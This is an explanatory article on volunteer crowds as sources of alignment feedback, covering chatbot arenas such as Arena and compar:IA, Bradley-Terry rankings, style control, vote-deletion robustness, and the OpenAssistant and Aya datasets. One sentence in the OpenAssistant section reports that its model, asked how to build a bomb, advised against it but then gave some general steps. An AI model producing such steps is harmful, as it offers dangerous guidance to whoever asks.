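# Volunteer and Gamified Crowds as Sources of Alignment Feedback

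## What volunteer feedback is and how it reaches a model

Alignment feedback is human judgement that developers use to make an AI system behave as people want, whether by training it, evaluating it or correcting its output. Much of it comes from paid annotators, but some comes from volunteer crowds, unpaid people who contribute out of interest, for recognition, for free access to a system or to help a public cause. Projects that depend on volunteers often use gamification (points, levels, leaderboards, badges or play) to keep them contributing. The best-known recent crowds use chatbot arenas, public sites where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one.

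Suppose a visitor to Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Two answers appear side by side. Answer A is short and recommends cold water, a little wool detergent, and no rubbing. Answer B is three times as long, has a numbered list, and recommends bleach, which ruins wool. The visitor does not know that and votes for B. Arena's *How It Works* explains that the site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

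That vote can go to three places. The first is a model leaderboard, which ranks AI models by the judgements they receive. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. The vote for B slightly raises the winning model's score and lowers the other's.

It can also help a developer choose between candidate versions of a product, even if no training takes place, because the developer can keep the version that people liked. Companies test many variants before a release, and Arena lets them enter unreleased ones under codenames. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer may test several variants and gets the results privately once the ratings settle, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If answer B came from one of those variants, the visitor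 has made that variant a little more likely to become the product. Arena tells visitors that their feedback can "directly influence which models move forward".

Finally, the vote can become training data. Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models so that they can improve them. Outsiders can rarely see what happens next, but Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the whole process for a small case in *RSI Arena*. They had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors at a conference and online compared the chatbots in blind votes. Each agent then received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own chatbot and had three more days to train. Nine of the ten ran preference optimisation, a family of methods that adjust a model directly towards winning answers and away from losing ones. One agent used a reward model, a separate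 model that scores answers, to pick prompts and to choose among saved versions. Eight of the ten chatbots then improved relative to a reference model from NVIDIA, though the extra training time may account for some of the gain.

### From a preference to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on preferences using a reward model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) breaks it into three steps: people rank a chatbot's answers, developers train a reward model on the rankings, and developers then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Training requires scores for far more answers than people could read, so the reward model provides them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this keeps down the amount of direct human input, and so the cost.

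The jumper shows how the reward model learns. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Say that early in training it gives answer A a score of 1.0 and answer B a score of 0.6. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap into a predicted chance that a person prefers B:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of A − score of B))

With these scores, the reward model predicts about a 40% chance that the visitor will choose B. The visitor chose B, so the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to raise B's score relative to A's. If the scores move to 0.7 for A and 1.1 for B, the predicted chance rises to about 60%. Developers repeat this over thousands or millions of pairs. The calculation doesn't include the visitor's reason for choosing B. The length, the numbered list and the bleach all affect the same score, and only other votes, some of them from people who know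 about wool, can separate their effects.

Next the developers freeze the reward model and let the chatbot answer new questions. The reward model might give 0.3 to a brief answer about coffee on a silk tie and 1.4 to a long one with a list, without anyone reading either. A training algorithm, commonly Proximal Policy Optimization, then makes answers like the long one more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble those it learned from.

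Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting fresh preferences on the improved chatbot's answers and using them to refine the reward model, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this online RLHF, as opposed to offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of preferences. A public arena suits online RLHF because it collects new votes every day.

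Preference judgements released as open data can shape chatbots whose makers never ran a crowd. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chatbot, involved no new human labelling. It used a ready-made reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which drew on preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Arena votes are also used to test reward models. On a test of 16,000 votes, the best *Skywork-Reward-V2* model scored 79.8, against 87.2 on a companion test where each question has a checkable answer. Popular taste seems harder to predict than correctness, although the two tests differ in other ways.

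### Who makes up the crowd

Paid annotation is one of the two usual alternatives to volunteer crowds. The client sets the task and the standard. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators a guideline for each item, required them to use a search engine for factual claims, and had them check code by getting a language model to run it. Such strict rules probably help annotators catch errors, but the researchers concede that they may miss minority preferences. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that a project manager or client, not the annotator, often chooses which values to apply.

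Researchers choose whom to invite to a recruited representative panel, so that it resembles some population in traits such as age, sex and region, and they ask everyone the same questions. Panel members are usually paid, but self-selection distinguishes a volunteer crowd from a panel more than pay does.

How much volunteers choose beyond whether to take part depends on the task. Arena voters ask their own questions, judge the answers by their own standards, and can vote as often as they like. In OpenAssistant, a 2023 project that built a set of training conversations, volunteers wrote and rated examples. That is much closer to an annotator's job, except that no employer can make volunteers finish the dull parts. The resulting dataset leans towards whoever had the most time, while a panel would give each member an equal share. In Community Notes, users of the social network X attach corrections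 to misleading posts. They choose which posts to judge as well as how to judge them, whereas an annotator would work through a queue and a panel would see a sample.

Moral dilemmas are the closest to an ordinary survey. The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, fixed the form of the questions in advance. Unlike most paid annotation, it had no right answers for a supervisor to check, and it differed from a survey panel mainly in who took part. Games are the least like a survey, because the useful judgement is a by-product of play. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the ESP Game of 2004, in which thousands of players produced millions of labels for images. Two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word, so agreement between strangers replaced a supervisor's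 checks. People who find such a game tedious are unlikely to play it, but a panel recruited to match the population would include many of them.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in commercial chatbots also collect unpaid feedback that can be used for the same kind of training, but the people who click are using a product and haven't joined a volunteer project. The company alone holds the data and decides what to do with it. A click also rates one answer without comparing it to another, so it gives less information than a pairwise preference about what would have been better. Santy and colleagues describe a similar case, the robotic vacuum cleaner that gathers data about a home while it cleans, and argue that such arrangements rely on trust, which companies can damage by using the data for other purposes.

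The line between volunteers and other users isn't always clear. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has turned 10% of single-model chat sessions into comparisons of two models since March 2026, and has counted those votes in its rankings since May. The users casting these votes came to chat. In France, the Pix platform for digital skills has put the government's chatbot arena into its AI course, and Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) expected in *compar:IA* that more than 1.5 million students would use the arena that way in 2026. Students who vote because the lesson calls for it are unpaid, but they are volunteers only in a loose sense.

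### Why anyone wants such a crowd

Good preference data is slow and expensive to collect, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes. The French arena compar:IA offers no pay, rankings or badges. Between October 2024 and February 2026, it drew more than 300,000 visitors, who submitted more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. By July, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) could analyse 137,293 French-language comparisons with a clear winner.

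Data from volunteers still costs money to collect. Termignon and colleagues report that the French service pays for the computing behind every answer. Arena covers its costs by selling evaluations to developers, a business that had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Volume is also a weaker reason to use a crowd than it was. Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million preference pairs, and in more than 99% of them a language model had produced the prompt, the answers or both. But they did not get satisfactory results from automatic curation alone, and relied on a much smaller set of human judgements to guide the rest. Crowds are probably more valuable today for new human judgements than for large amounts of data.

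Part of that value comes from the questions. Visitors to the French arena can pick a suggested prompt, but fewer than 6% of queries use one; visitors write the rest themselves. LMArena has said that around 70% of the prompts on its site each month are new, and argued that no model can therefore prepare for them. A model can't memorise answers to new prompts, but it can still learn what voters like, because a preference for long answers with lists carries over from one topic to another.

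The case for volunteer feedback is stronger when it comes to language coverage. French makes up 89% of the prompts at compar:IA, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in an open dataset from the original Chatbot Arena team. More than 95% of the pairs that Liu and colleagues collected are in English. For a language with few paid annotators and little commercial demand, a public arena may be the only practical way to get preference data that anyone can reuse. Termignon and colleagues planned to publish data for other languages, starting with Danish.

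Another argument is legitimacy, the idea that people who live with a system should have some say in how it behaves. Ziems and colleagues observe that most users have little influence over the design of language models. They add that models also affect people who never use one, such as a patient whose doctor uses a model to take clinical notes. An open arena gives the doctor a say but not the patient, who has no particular reason to visit it. Even the doctor's say is limited if voters cannot find out which of the three uses their votes went to.

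### Considered judgement and four tests

All of these reasons assume that the crowd's judgements are worth following. A demanding standard for that is considered judgement, meaning a view that a person holds after getting relevant information, time and reasons, and would still endorse on reflection. The vote for answer B fails this standard because the visitor would take it back after learning what bleach does to wool. Votes in the arena that Huang and colleagues ran are harder to judge. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Some voters may have mistaken length for quality, while others may have wanted the detail and would still want it after thinking it over. The researchers call votes "partial measurements of what people value".

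Nobody can observe directly what a person would endorse on reflection, but four questions give indirect evidence.

1. Is the judgement informed? The person should know, or be able to find out, what bears on the choice. One check is to show voters the missing fact and count how many switch.
2. Is it stable over time? Someone who sees the same two answers again a week later, in the same circumstances, should mostly choose the same way.
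3. Is it representative of those affected? The comparison is between the contributors and everyone who will use the system or live with its effects, which is a wider group than the site's visitors.
4. Is it robust to manipulation? What matters here is how many coordinated accounts it would take to move the result, and whether the operator would notice.

A judgement can pass some of these tests and fail others. A large, honest crowd drawn from every part of society might go on recommending bleach for wool for years, even though bleach damages it. A dozen textile conservators would give the right advice but represent hardly anyone. Not every vote needs to pass every test. If the question is which of two limericks is funnier, the voter's first reaction is probably the right thing to measure.

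## Chatbot arenas: from blind votes to a ranking

The largest chatbot arena started as a university project. LMSYS, a research group with members from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). In September 2024 the arena moved to its own site, as LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) records, and became known as LMArena. It changed its name to Arena in January 2026. By then it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, according to Arena's *LMArena is now Arena* (2026).

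*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 240,000 votes and reported that the crowd agreed well with expert raters. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. It had gained about 50,000 votes in four days. Arena reported 60 million conversations a month in January, so at most a few percent appear to end in a vote that counts, although the figures come from different months and the conversations include work on images and code.

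### One battle

The visitor with the wine-stained jumper types the question into Battle Mode and gets two answers, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The platform picks the two models, and it changes how often each one appears as it adds new models and retires old ones. Before voting, the visitor can ask a follow-up question, which the same two models answer. The visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how voters' standards rise over time, describes this procedure. After the vote reveals the models' names, two new models answer any further questions, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains.

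Hiding the names stops people from voting for a brand. For the same reason, Arena doesn't count votes from its side-by-side mode, where visitors choose the models and know which is which. A visitor can still spoil a blind battle by asking a model who made it. Arena uses a language model to find and discard these conversations, which made up less than 4% of votes in July 2025. It also limits the number of battles it keeps for each of the most repeated prompts, which removes about another 10%. Since September 2025, it has excluded voters whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

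In May 2026, Arena began counting battles that interrupt ordinary chats, which introduced two further biases. People favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat, even though they couldn't see any names. Arena doesn't explain the second bias, but people may get used to one company's way of writing, or a related model may continue the conversation more smoothly. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them when it calculates the scores.

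### From votes to scores

Arena's scores come from the same Bradley-Terry curve that reward models use, but in the units of the Elo system for rating chess players. If model i has a score of Ri and model j has a score of Rj, the predicted chance that i wins is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ri − Rj) / 400))

For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time. The table applies the formula to pairs from Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. The last column shows roughly how many direct battles, excluding ties, are needed to tell the result from a coin toss with 95% confidence.

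| Gap | Higher model | Lower model | Expected wins for the higher model | Direct battles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,526) | The model in 122nd place (1,426) | 64% | About 50 |
| 20 points | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) | Claude Opus 5.5 (1,507) | 53% | About 1,200 |
| 2 points | Claude Fable 5 (1,504) | Claude Fable 5.1 (1,502) | 50.3% | About 116,000 |

Scores near the top of the leaderboard are close together. A model more than 120 places below the leader would win more than a third of its battles against it. The two Fable models are two points apart, and a visitor could use both for years without noticing the difference.

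In practice, Arena needs fewer direct battles than this because the formula also uses indirect evidence. If model X beats model Y in 64 of 100 battles, and Y beats Z in 64 of 100, then X is 100 points above Y and 200 above Z, so it should beat Z about 76% of the time, even if the two have never battled. With hundreds of models, no set of scores fits every result exactly, so a program uses maximum likelihood estimation to find the scores that make the full set of recorded votes most probable.

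The basic formula only allows for wins and losses, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The vote records used in that paper listed only a win for A, a win for B, or a tie. "Both are bad" therefore had no separate effect on the scores, and two dangerous answers could count the same as two excellent ones.

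The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model would change none of them. The site therefore fixes the score of one old model and measures the others from there. In the version that Huang, Shen and colleagues describe, that was the open model Mixtral 8x7B, fixed at 1,114. A score of 1,527 shows how a model does against the other entrants, but not whether its answers are good enough to rely on.

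Each score also has an error margin. A few days before the 22 November leaderboard, Arena gave Gemini 4 Carbon a margin of ±10, based on 4,273 votes, and Claude Opus 5.5 a margin of ±6, based on 15,793. Their ranges, 1,516 to 1,536 and 1,501 to 1,513, didn't overlap, so the gap between their scores was probably real. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had margins of ±4 and ±5, which were larger than the gap between their scores.

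Arena turns these ranges into a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model might deserve. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. Its worst place is one plus the number of other models whose range reaches above the bottom of its own. Fable 5 was fifth on the list, with a spread of 3 to 10. Fable 5.1 was seventh, with a spread of 3 to 14.

### What the formula assumes

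The error margins cover only chance variation in the votes. They are accurate only if the formula describes how people vote reasonably well, and the formula makes some strong assumptions.

The overall ranking assumes that each model has a single strength, whatever the task. The overall scores give Gemini 4 Carbon a 53% chance of beating Claude Opus 5.5, but the two were tied at 1,518 in Arena's creative-writing ranking for the same day. Claude Fable 5.2 was first in that ranking and eighth overall. An overall score is an average across whatever visitors happened to ask, so a different mix of questions would produce a different order.

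The formula also treats voters as interchangeable. If half of them always prefer model X because it is brief, and the other half always prefer Y because it is warm, each model wins 50% of the battles. The formula then gives them equal scores, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart, and a developer reading the leaderboard couldn't tell that voters were split. Votes also count as independent evidence, although one enthusiast can cast hundreds. If many votes come from a few people, the true uncertainty is larger than the margins of error suggest.

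Finally, models need to face comparable prompts and opponents. Random pairing helps at any one time, but models join in different months and some collect far more votes than others. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared several ranking systems and found that Bradley-Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Uneven numbers could make a newcomer look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to battles between pairs that meet often and more to those between pairs that rarely meet. This makes the ranking fairer to new models but widens the error margins, because a small number of votes now carries more of the weight.

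### Taking style out of the score

People often vote for long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) took up the question of why a small model, GPT-4o mini, ranked so high and Claude so low. The researchers introduced style control, which adds the length of the answers and their use of headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

effective gap = (score of A − score of B) + effect of length + effect of formatting

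If being three times as long as the other answer were worth 30 points, two equally strong models would split their battles 54 to 46 in favour of the one with the longer answer. The plain formula would rate that model as stronger. Style control would attribute the extra wins to length and keep the two scores equal. The calculation can separate length from strength because most models write the longer answer in some battles and the shorter one in others.

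Rankings changed noticeably when LMSYS did this. GPT-4o mini fell, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Style control can only correct for features that someone has thought to measure. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added a control for the emotional tone of an answer, and they warn that other influences may remain. A confident manner, for example, is harder to count than headers. A larger problem is that style and quality often go together. An answer to a tax question may be long because it covers an exception that the short answer missed. If voters prefer it for that reason, correcting for length unfairly lowers the model's score. We can't tell from the votes alone how much of the preference for length has this cause, because nobody assigned lengths to answers at random.

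The effects of style also vary between tasks. In August 2025 Arena found that they were different when models answered questions by searching the web, and it returned to the plain formula for that leaderboard while it studied them.

Style control also does not improve the votes themselves. In the jumper example, it would discount answer B's length and numbered list, but the voter would still not know about the bleach. A developer who trains on the raw votes also trains in the preference for length, unless they correct for it separately.

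### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM found that deleting as few as two of the 57,477 votes in an older public Chatbot Arena dataset would change the model at the top of the leaderboard.

Finding those two votes by trial and error would have been slow because there are about 1.65 billion possible pairs. The researchers estimated how much removing each vote individually would change the gap between two models' scores. They sorted the votes by that estimate, deleted the most influential ones and recalculated the scores in full. The recalculation confirms any change in order they report, but the method can miss other small sets of votes that would also change the order. The check took less than three minutes on a laptop.

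In both votes, one of the two leading models, which were both versions of GPT-4, unexpectedly lost, once to the model in 43rd place and once to the model in 45th. Such upsets carry a lot of weight in a Bradley-Terry calculation, because a vote's effect on a score depends on how far the result was from the prediction. When a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, the defeat lowers its score almost twice as much as a defeat by an equal would. A language model that the researchers used as a judge classed both votes as unusual. They may have been careless clicks, or the two voters may have preferred the weaker models' answers.

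Other datasets varied in robustness. Search Arena, Vision Arena and Webdev Arena are offshoots of Chatbot Arena for web search, images and website building. MT-bench is a set of 80 questions that researchers wrote to separate strong models from weak ones. The basketball and tennis results serve as comparisons.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes or matches | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
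| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | None | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

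The researchers think MT-bench did best because it used expert annotators and carefully chosen questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models. A ranking of a few models with well-spaced scores is bound to be harder to change than a ranking of dozens with close scores, and the study found that sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores. Using a language model as the judge didn't consistently help or hurt.

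The two-vote result is less alarming than it sounds, because it describes the most damaging deletion possible. Removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The result also doesn't mean that the crowd judged badly. Arena's November 2026 leaderboard still has the two GPT-4 models level at 1,313, after more than 90,000 votes each. They are about equally popular, but a ranked list has to put one of them first. Other researchers have studied a different threat, which is people deliberately adding votes.

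The study undermines the habit of treating first place as an achievement in itself. The uncertainty in the scores matters for developers too. A private test of an unreleased model requires at least 1,000 votes, and at around that number the error margin is still about ±20 points. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring of two variants that are ten points apart may well be choosing by luck.

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that arenas could ask voters how confident they are, filter out prompts that don't distinguish between models, and send specialised questions to people who can judge the answers. Each change would probably make votes more informative, but they would also require more effort from visitors, who can currently vote with one click.

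### Data, prompts and rankings by task

The MIT and IBM researchers could run their check because Chatbot Arena had published its votes. LMArena later released another dataset of about 140,000 comparisons, along with Arena-Rank, the open-source code behind its leaderboards. Anyone who disagrees with how the code handles ties or style can change it and recompute the ranking from the public votes.

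The votes are also useful for training. Arena used 5 million of its pairwise votes, together with explicit scoring criteria, to train an open image generator called FLUX.2-dev. The trained model reached second place on Arena's own image leaderboard. This shows that a model can learn what voters like from their votes, although the test favors the model because the leaderboard is built from the same crowd's votes.

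Because visitors bring their own questions, Arena can also sort the battles by subject and difficulty. It treats about a third of prompts as hard and, since November 2025, has put the most demanding 5.5% into an "Expert" ranking. Eight other rankings cover occupational fields such as medicine, law and software. These are more useful than the overall list for someone choosing a model for a particular job, but each is based on fewer votes. In one narrower ranking, the leading model's score had a margin of error of ±25 points on 605 votes.

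A single vote is also a poor way to judge long tasks in which an AI agent edits files or runs programs, since the user may not see much of what it did. Arena's agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, relies partly on users' behaviour instead, such as whether they download the resulting file or have to correct the agent.

### compar:IA, a public arena

The French government created compar:IA to make French-language data available for training AI models while respecting copyright. French is scarce in the training data of many models, and made up only 0.16% of the training text for Llama 2, a widely used open model from Meta. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the government's digital directorate, opened the arena in October 2024, at first using code from Chatbot Arena. They wanted to collect French prompts and preferences for anyone to use, and to teach the public that AI models differ,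 have biases and consume energy.

The site tries to make taking part easy for people who know little about AI. Visitors don't need an account and can start as soon as they tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data. They can react to individual messages as well as vote on the whole conversation, so the data can show that someone liked one model's first reply but preferred the other model overall. After the vote, the site names the models and estimates how much energy each one used. The estimate comes too late to affect that vote, but regular visitors might start to associate long answers with high energy use.

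Most battles pair two models at random, but visitors have other options. In the July 2026 data that *What Wins a Vote?* analysed, 19% of the votes with a clear winner came from pairs that visitors had picked, and 8% from battles that deliberately matched a large model with a small one. Visitors who pick the pair only have to guess which model is which, so their votes are less blind than the rest.

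By February 2026, science, technology and education accounted for almost a third of the site's prompts, which Termignon and colleagues attribute to heavy use in schools and universities. In November 2025 the site added a model leaderboard, also based on Bradley-Terry scores. The team updates it weekly and describes it as a tool for exploration and education rather than a formal test of the models.

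The team publishes the conversations, votes and reactions under Etalab 2.0, the French state's standard open licence. Before publication, a language model checks for personal information, and the team removes every conversation in which the model finds any, about 5% of the data. A larger restriction for a project that set out to supply training data is that users may analyse the answers of proprietary models and some open ones but not train on them. In February, 29 of the 104 available models were proprietary. If the site paired all 104 evenly, nearly half of the battles would include at least one proprietary model.

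It is hard to tell how much the data has improved any model. By February, 778 people had requested access through the main hosting site. The team surveyed them in October 2025 and got 25 replies, about a third of which mentioned model training.

Other countries can reuse the open-source software, and Denmark is the first partner. The team wants to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each new language, but Danish had only 1,240 prompts by February. For now the French team makes a separate agreement with each country, but it hopes the partners will eventually run the project together.

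Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that their visitors are probably more interested in AI than the average French person, and that promotion through schools and institutions adds to the imbalance. The site doesn't collect visitors' age, job or education, which makes it easy to take part but means nobody can measure how unrepresentative the votes are or reweight them to match the population.

The questions are skewed as well. Any prompt may end up in a public dataset, so people avoid asking about confidential work, and few questions cover fields such as law and healthcare. Visitors may also ask short questions to test the models rather than to finish a real task. The site's emphasis on French may encourage more questions about French culture than people would ask elsewhere.

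Some differences between models come from how the site runs them. At first, proprietary models usually came with a system prompt (standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave), while the open models had none. Some hosting companies may also run compressed versions of open models without saying so. A poor setup can therefore lead to a low score even if the model is good. Response speed may also influence voters, and some people probably vote without reading both answers.

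People comparing two answers also notice a difference in tone at once but may miss an omitted fact or a safety problem, especially if both answers share it. The team is considering separate arenas for professions, with selected participants and stricter access, where people could judge answers about their own work. It may also invite visitors to the main site to say how familiar they are with AI.

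## Volunteers who write and rate training data

Unlike Arena visitors, who judge answers written by models, OpenAssistant's volunteers also wrote the answers, so that anyone could train a ChatGPT-style assistant without a company's private data. The 2023 project has ended, but it published its whole procedure along with its data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people took part.

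### One conversation tree

OpenAssistant collected conversations as trees. Each tree starts with an opening prompt and branches wherever a message has more than one reply. Writing opening prompts was one of the most popular tasks, so the platform used a lottery to choose which prompts to continue, with only a fixed number active at a time. Of the 66,497 trees in the full dataset, 52,159 consist of a single unanswered prompt.

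If the jumper question wins the lottery, several other volunteers review it. They mark whether it is spam or breaks a rule (for example, by containing someone's personal details) and rate how good it is. If the question fails the review, the platform abandons the tree and removes it from the dataset.

If it passes, volunteers start adding to the tree. They take on one small task at a time, so little is lost when somebody leaves. One plays the assistant and explains how to treat the stain, and others write alternative answers to the same question. Somebody else plays the user and asks whether the treatment also works on silk. Under the guidelines, volunteers playing the assistant were supposed to use verified information, warn about risks and keep answers concise. Those playing the user had more freedom, to encourage variety.

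Other volunteers then label each reply, using tags for rule violations and five-point scales for qualities such as politeness and creativity. The platform automatically removes messages that several people flag as spam, and moderators review other violations. Removing a message also removes every reply below it, even if nothing is wrong with those replies.

Volunteers also ranked the assistant's replies by dragging them into order. Under the guidelines, they were supposed to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore length and their own beliefs. They were to rank an honest "I don't know" above a false answer and below a correct one. When labelling a reply, they were supposed to look up its facts, and to skip it if they couldn't tell whether it was right. For the reply about the jumper, this check would have shown that bleach damages wool. Volunteers in arenas are expected to do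 far less work, although OpenAssistant couldn't enforce its guidelines.

Volunteers carried out more than 625,000 tasks. The full dataset contains 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including 8,576 messages written by machines. A tree is complete when it reaches a maximum number of messages, or another stopping point, and moderation has finished. Only 10,968 trees, about one in six, were complete, and these had an average of eight messages each.

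### Merging nine opinions

People who rank the same replies often disagree. OpenAssistant had several people rank each set of replies independently and merged the results with a version of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman described in 1987. Suppose nine people rank replies A, B and C:

- Four say A > B > C.
- Three say B > C > A.
- Two say C > A > B.

The method first counts how many people prefer each reply to each of the others.

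| Majority preference | Votes | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 to 2 | Locks it in first |
| A over B | 6 to 3 | Locks it in second |
| C over A | 5 to 4 | Skips it |

The majorities form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No ranking can satisfy all three. The method starts with the largest majority and works down, skipping any result that would complete a cycle. It has already placed A above B and B above C, so it skips C's win over A, and the final order is A > B > C.

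That order places A above C even though five of the nine people preferred C. A reward model trained only on the merged order learns to score A above C as if no one had disagreed. The merged order also doesn't record whether a majority was narrow or unanimous.

The Bradley-Terry model would instead give A and B equal scores, with C behind, because A and B each win 10 of their 18 individual comparisons. Both methods use the same nine opinions, so whether A ranks above B depends entirely on the method. Like Arena's scores, the merged order doesn't show whether people were split or found the replies about equally good.

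### How the trained models did

The OpenAssistant team used the conversations for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In their main test, they compared a fine-tuned version of Pythia-12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, with GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They collected 7,042 comparisons in 348 submissions. Excluding ties, people preferred the OpenAssistant model 48.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.28 points.

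That was slightly behind GPT-3.5, a leading commercial product. As with Arena's scores, the margin of error is probably too narrow, because each submission contained about 20 comparisons.

Some of the answers that Kilcher and colleagues printed side by side show mistakes that a preference test can miss. When a user asked why a short Haskell program failed, OpenAssistant blamed the indentation, while GPT-3.5 correctly explained that the program would run forever on even numbers. OpenAssistant also wrongly warned a user looking for vegetarian Parmesan that soy milk contains a protein from cow's milk. When asked how to build a bomb, it advised against doing so but then gave some general steps. These few examples can't show how common such mistakes were.

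A later version of *OpenAssistant Conversations* added results from standard benchmarks. The fine-tuned Pythia-12B scored 60.28, and the original model scored 60.33. The volunteers' examples seem to have trained the model to answer in a way people liked without adding to its knowledge.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also stronger evidence about the volunteers' writing than about their rankings, because the team was still working on chatbots trained with RLHF when it reported the result. It had already released reward models trained on the rankings.

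### Aya and the languages that others left out

A project that relies on volunteers to come forward collects data in the languages of the people who hear about it. English and Spanish dominate the OpenAssistant data. The project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community, and prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised it.

Aya, a year-long project run by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, sought speakers of other languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. They produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, 31 of which have few digital resources.

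Contributors could write an example from scratch, edit an existing one or rate other people's work. To give them something to edit, the team loaded the site with about a million machine-translated examples, which also showed newcomers what a prompt and an answer should look like. Original writing made up 68% of the final dataset, and edited examples made up the rest. The team kept an edit only if it changed at least five characters, and included a language only if it had at least 50 contributions.

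English makes up just 2% of the examples. Malagasy has the most examples (14,597) and Kurdish the fewest (79). Wolof was not on the team's original list of 101 languages, but enough speakers contributed for the project to include it.

| | OpenAssistant | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | More than 13,500 | 2,997 |
| Languages | 35, dominated by English and Spanish | 65, with 2% of examples in English |
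| Material | 161,443 messages in branching conversations | 204,114 pairs of a prompt and an answer |
| Main quality check | Several people label a message and rank rival replies | Another contributor edits an example, and others rate the edit |
| Most direct use | Imitation and reward models | Imitation |

Both projects also used points and contributor leaderboards to encourage good work. OpenAssistant's main check, ranking replies, makes even a poor reply useful, because a reward model can learn from the rankings which replies are worse. Aya's main check, editing, can repair a poor answer, which is valuable in a language with few examples. But the Aya dataset includes every original example as well as the edited versions, so a model trained to imitate the data learns from both the weak answer and the improved one.

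Editing also made answers longer, by 25% on average, because the guidelines encouraged contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Longer examples also tended to get higher approval from other contributors, though the correlation was modest (0.27). A model trained on these examples will learn to write longer answers whether or not the question needs them.

### What the Aya model gained

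In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) used the data to train a chatbot for 101 languages. They started from mT5, an older Google model with 13 billion parameters, because it covered more languages than any other open model of its kind. mT5 did not cover Wolof, so the Wolof speakers' examples went unused.

The most informative comparison is with mT0x, which the team trained from the same base model on an older collection of language tasks. The Aya model scored 13.1% higher on tests with a fixed set of answers and 11.7% higher on tests that required writing. Paid professional annotators in seven languages preferred its answers about three-quarters of the time. They found repetition, factual errors and bad grammar in its answers, particularly in Russian and Serbian, but the older models often gave answers that were nonsensical or in the wrong language.

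The volunteers' examples account for only part of the result. The training mix contained 203 million examples, most of them adapted from existing datasets or machine-translated. The volunteers' examples would have made up less than 1% of the training run if each had been used once. The final recipe repeated them until they made up 10%, so the model trained on each one about a dozen times. Volunteers also wrote templates in their own languages that turned existing datasets into another 18.9 million examples.

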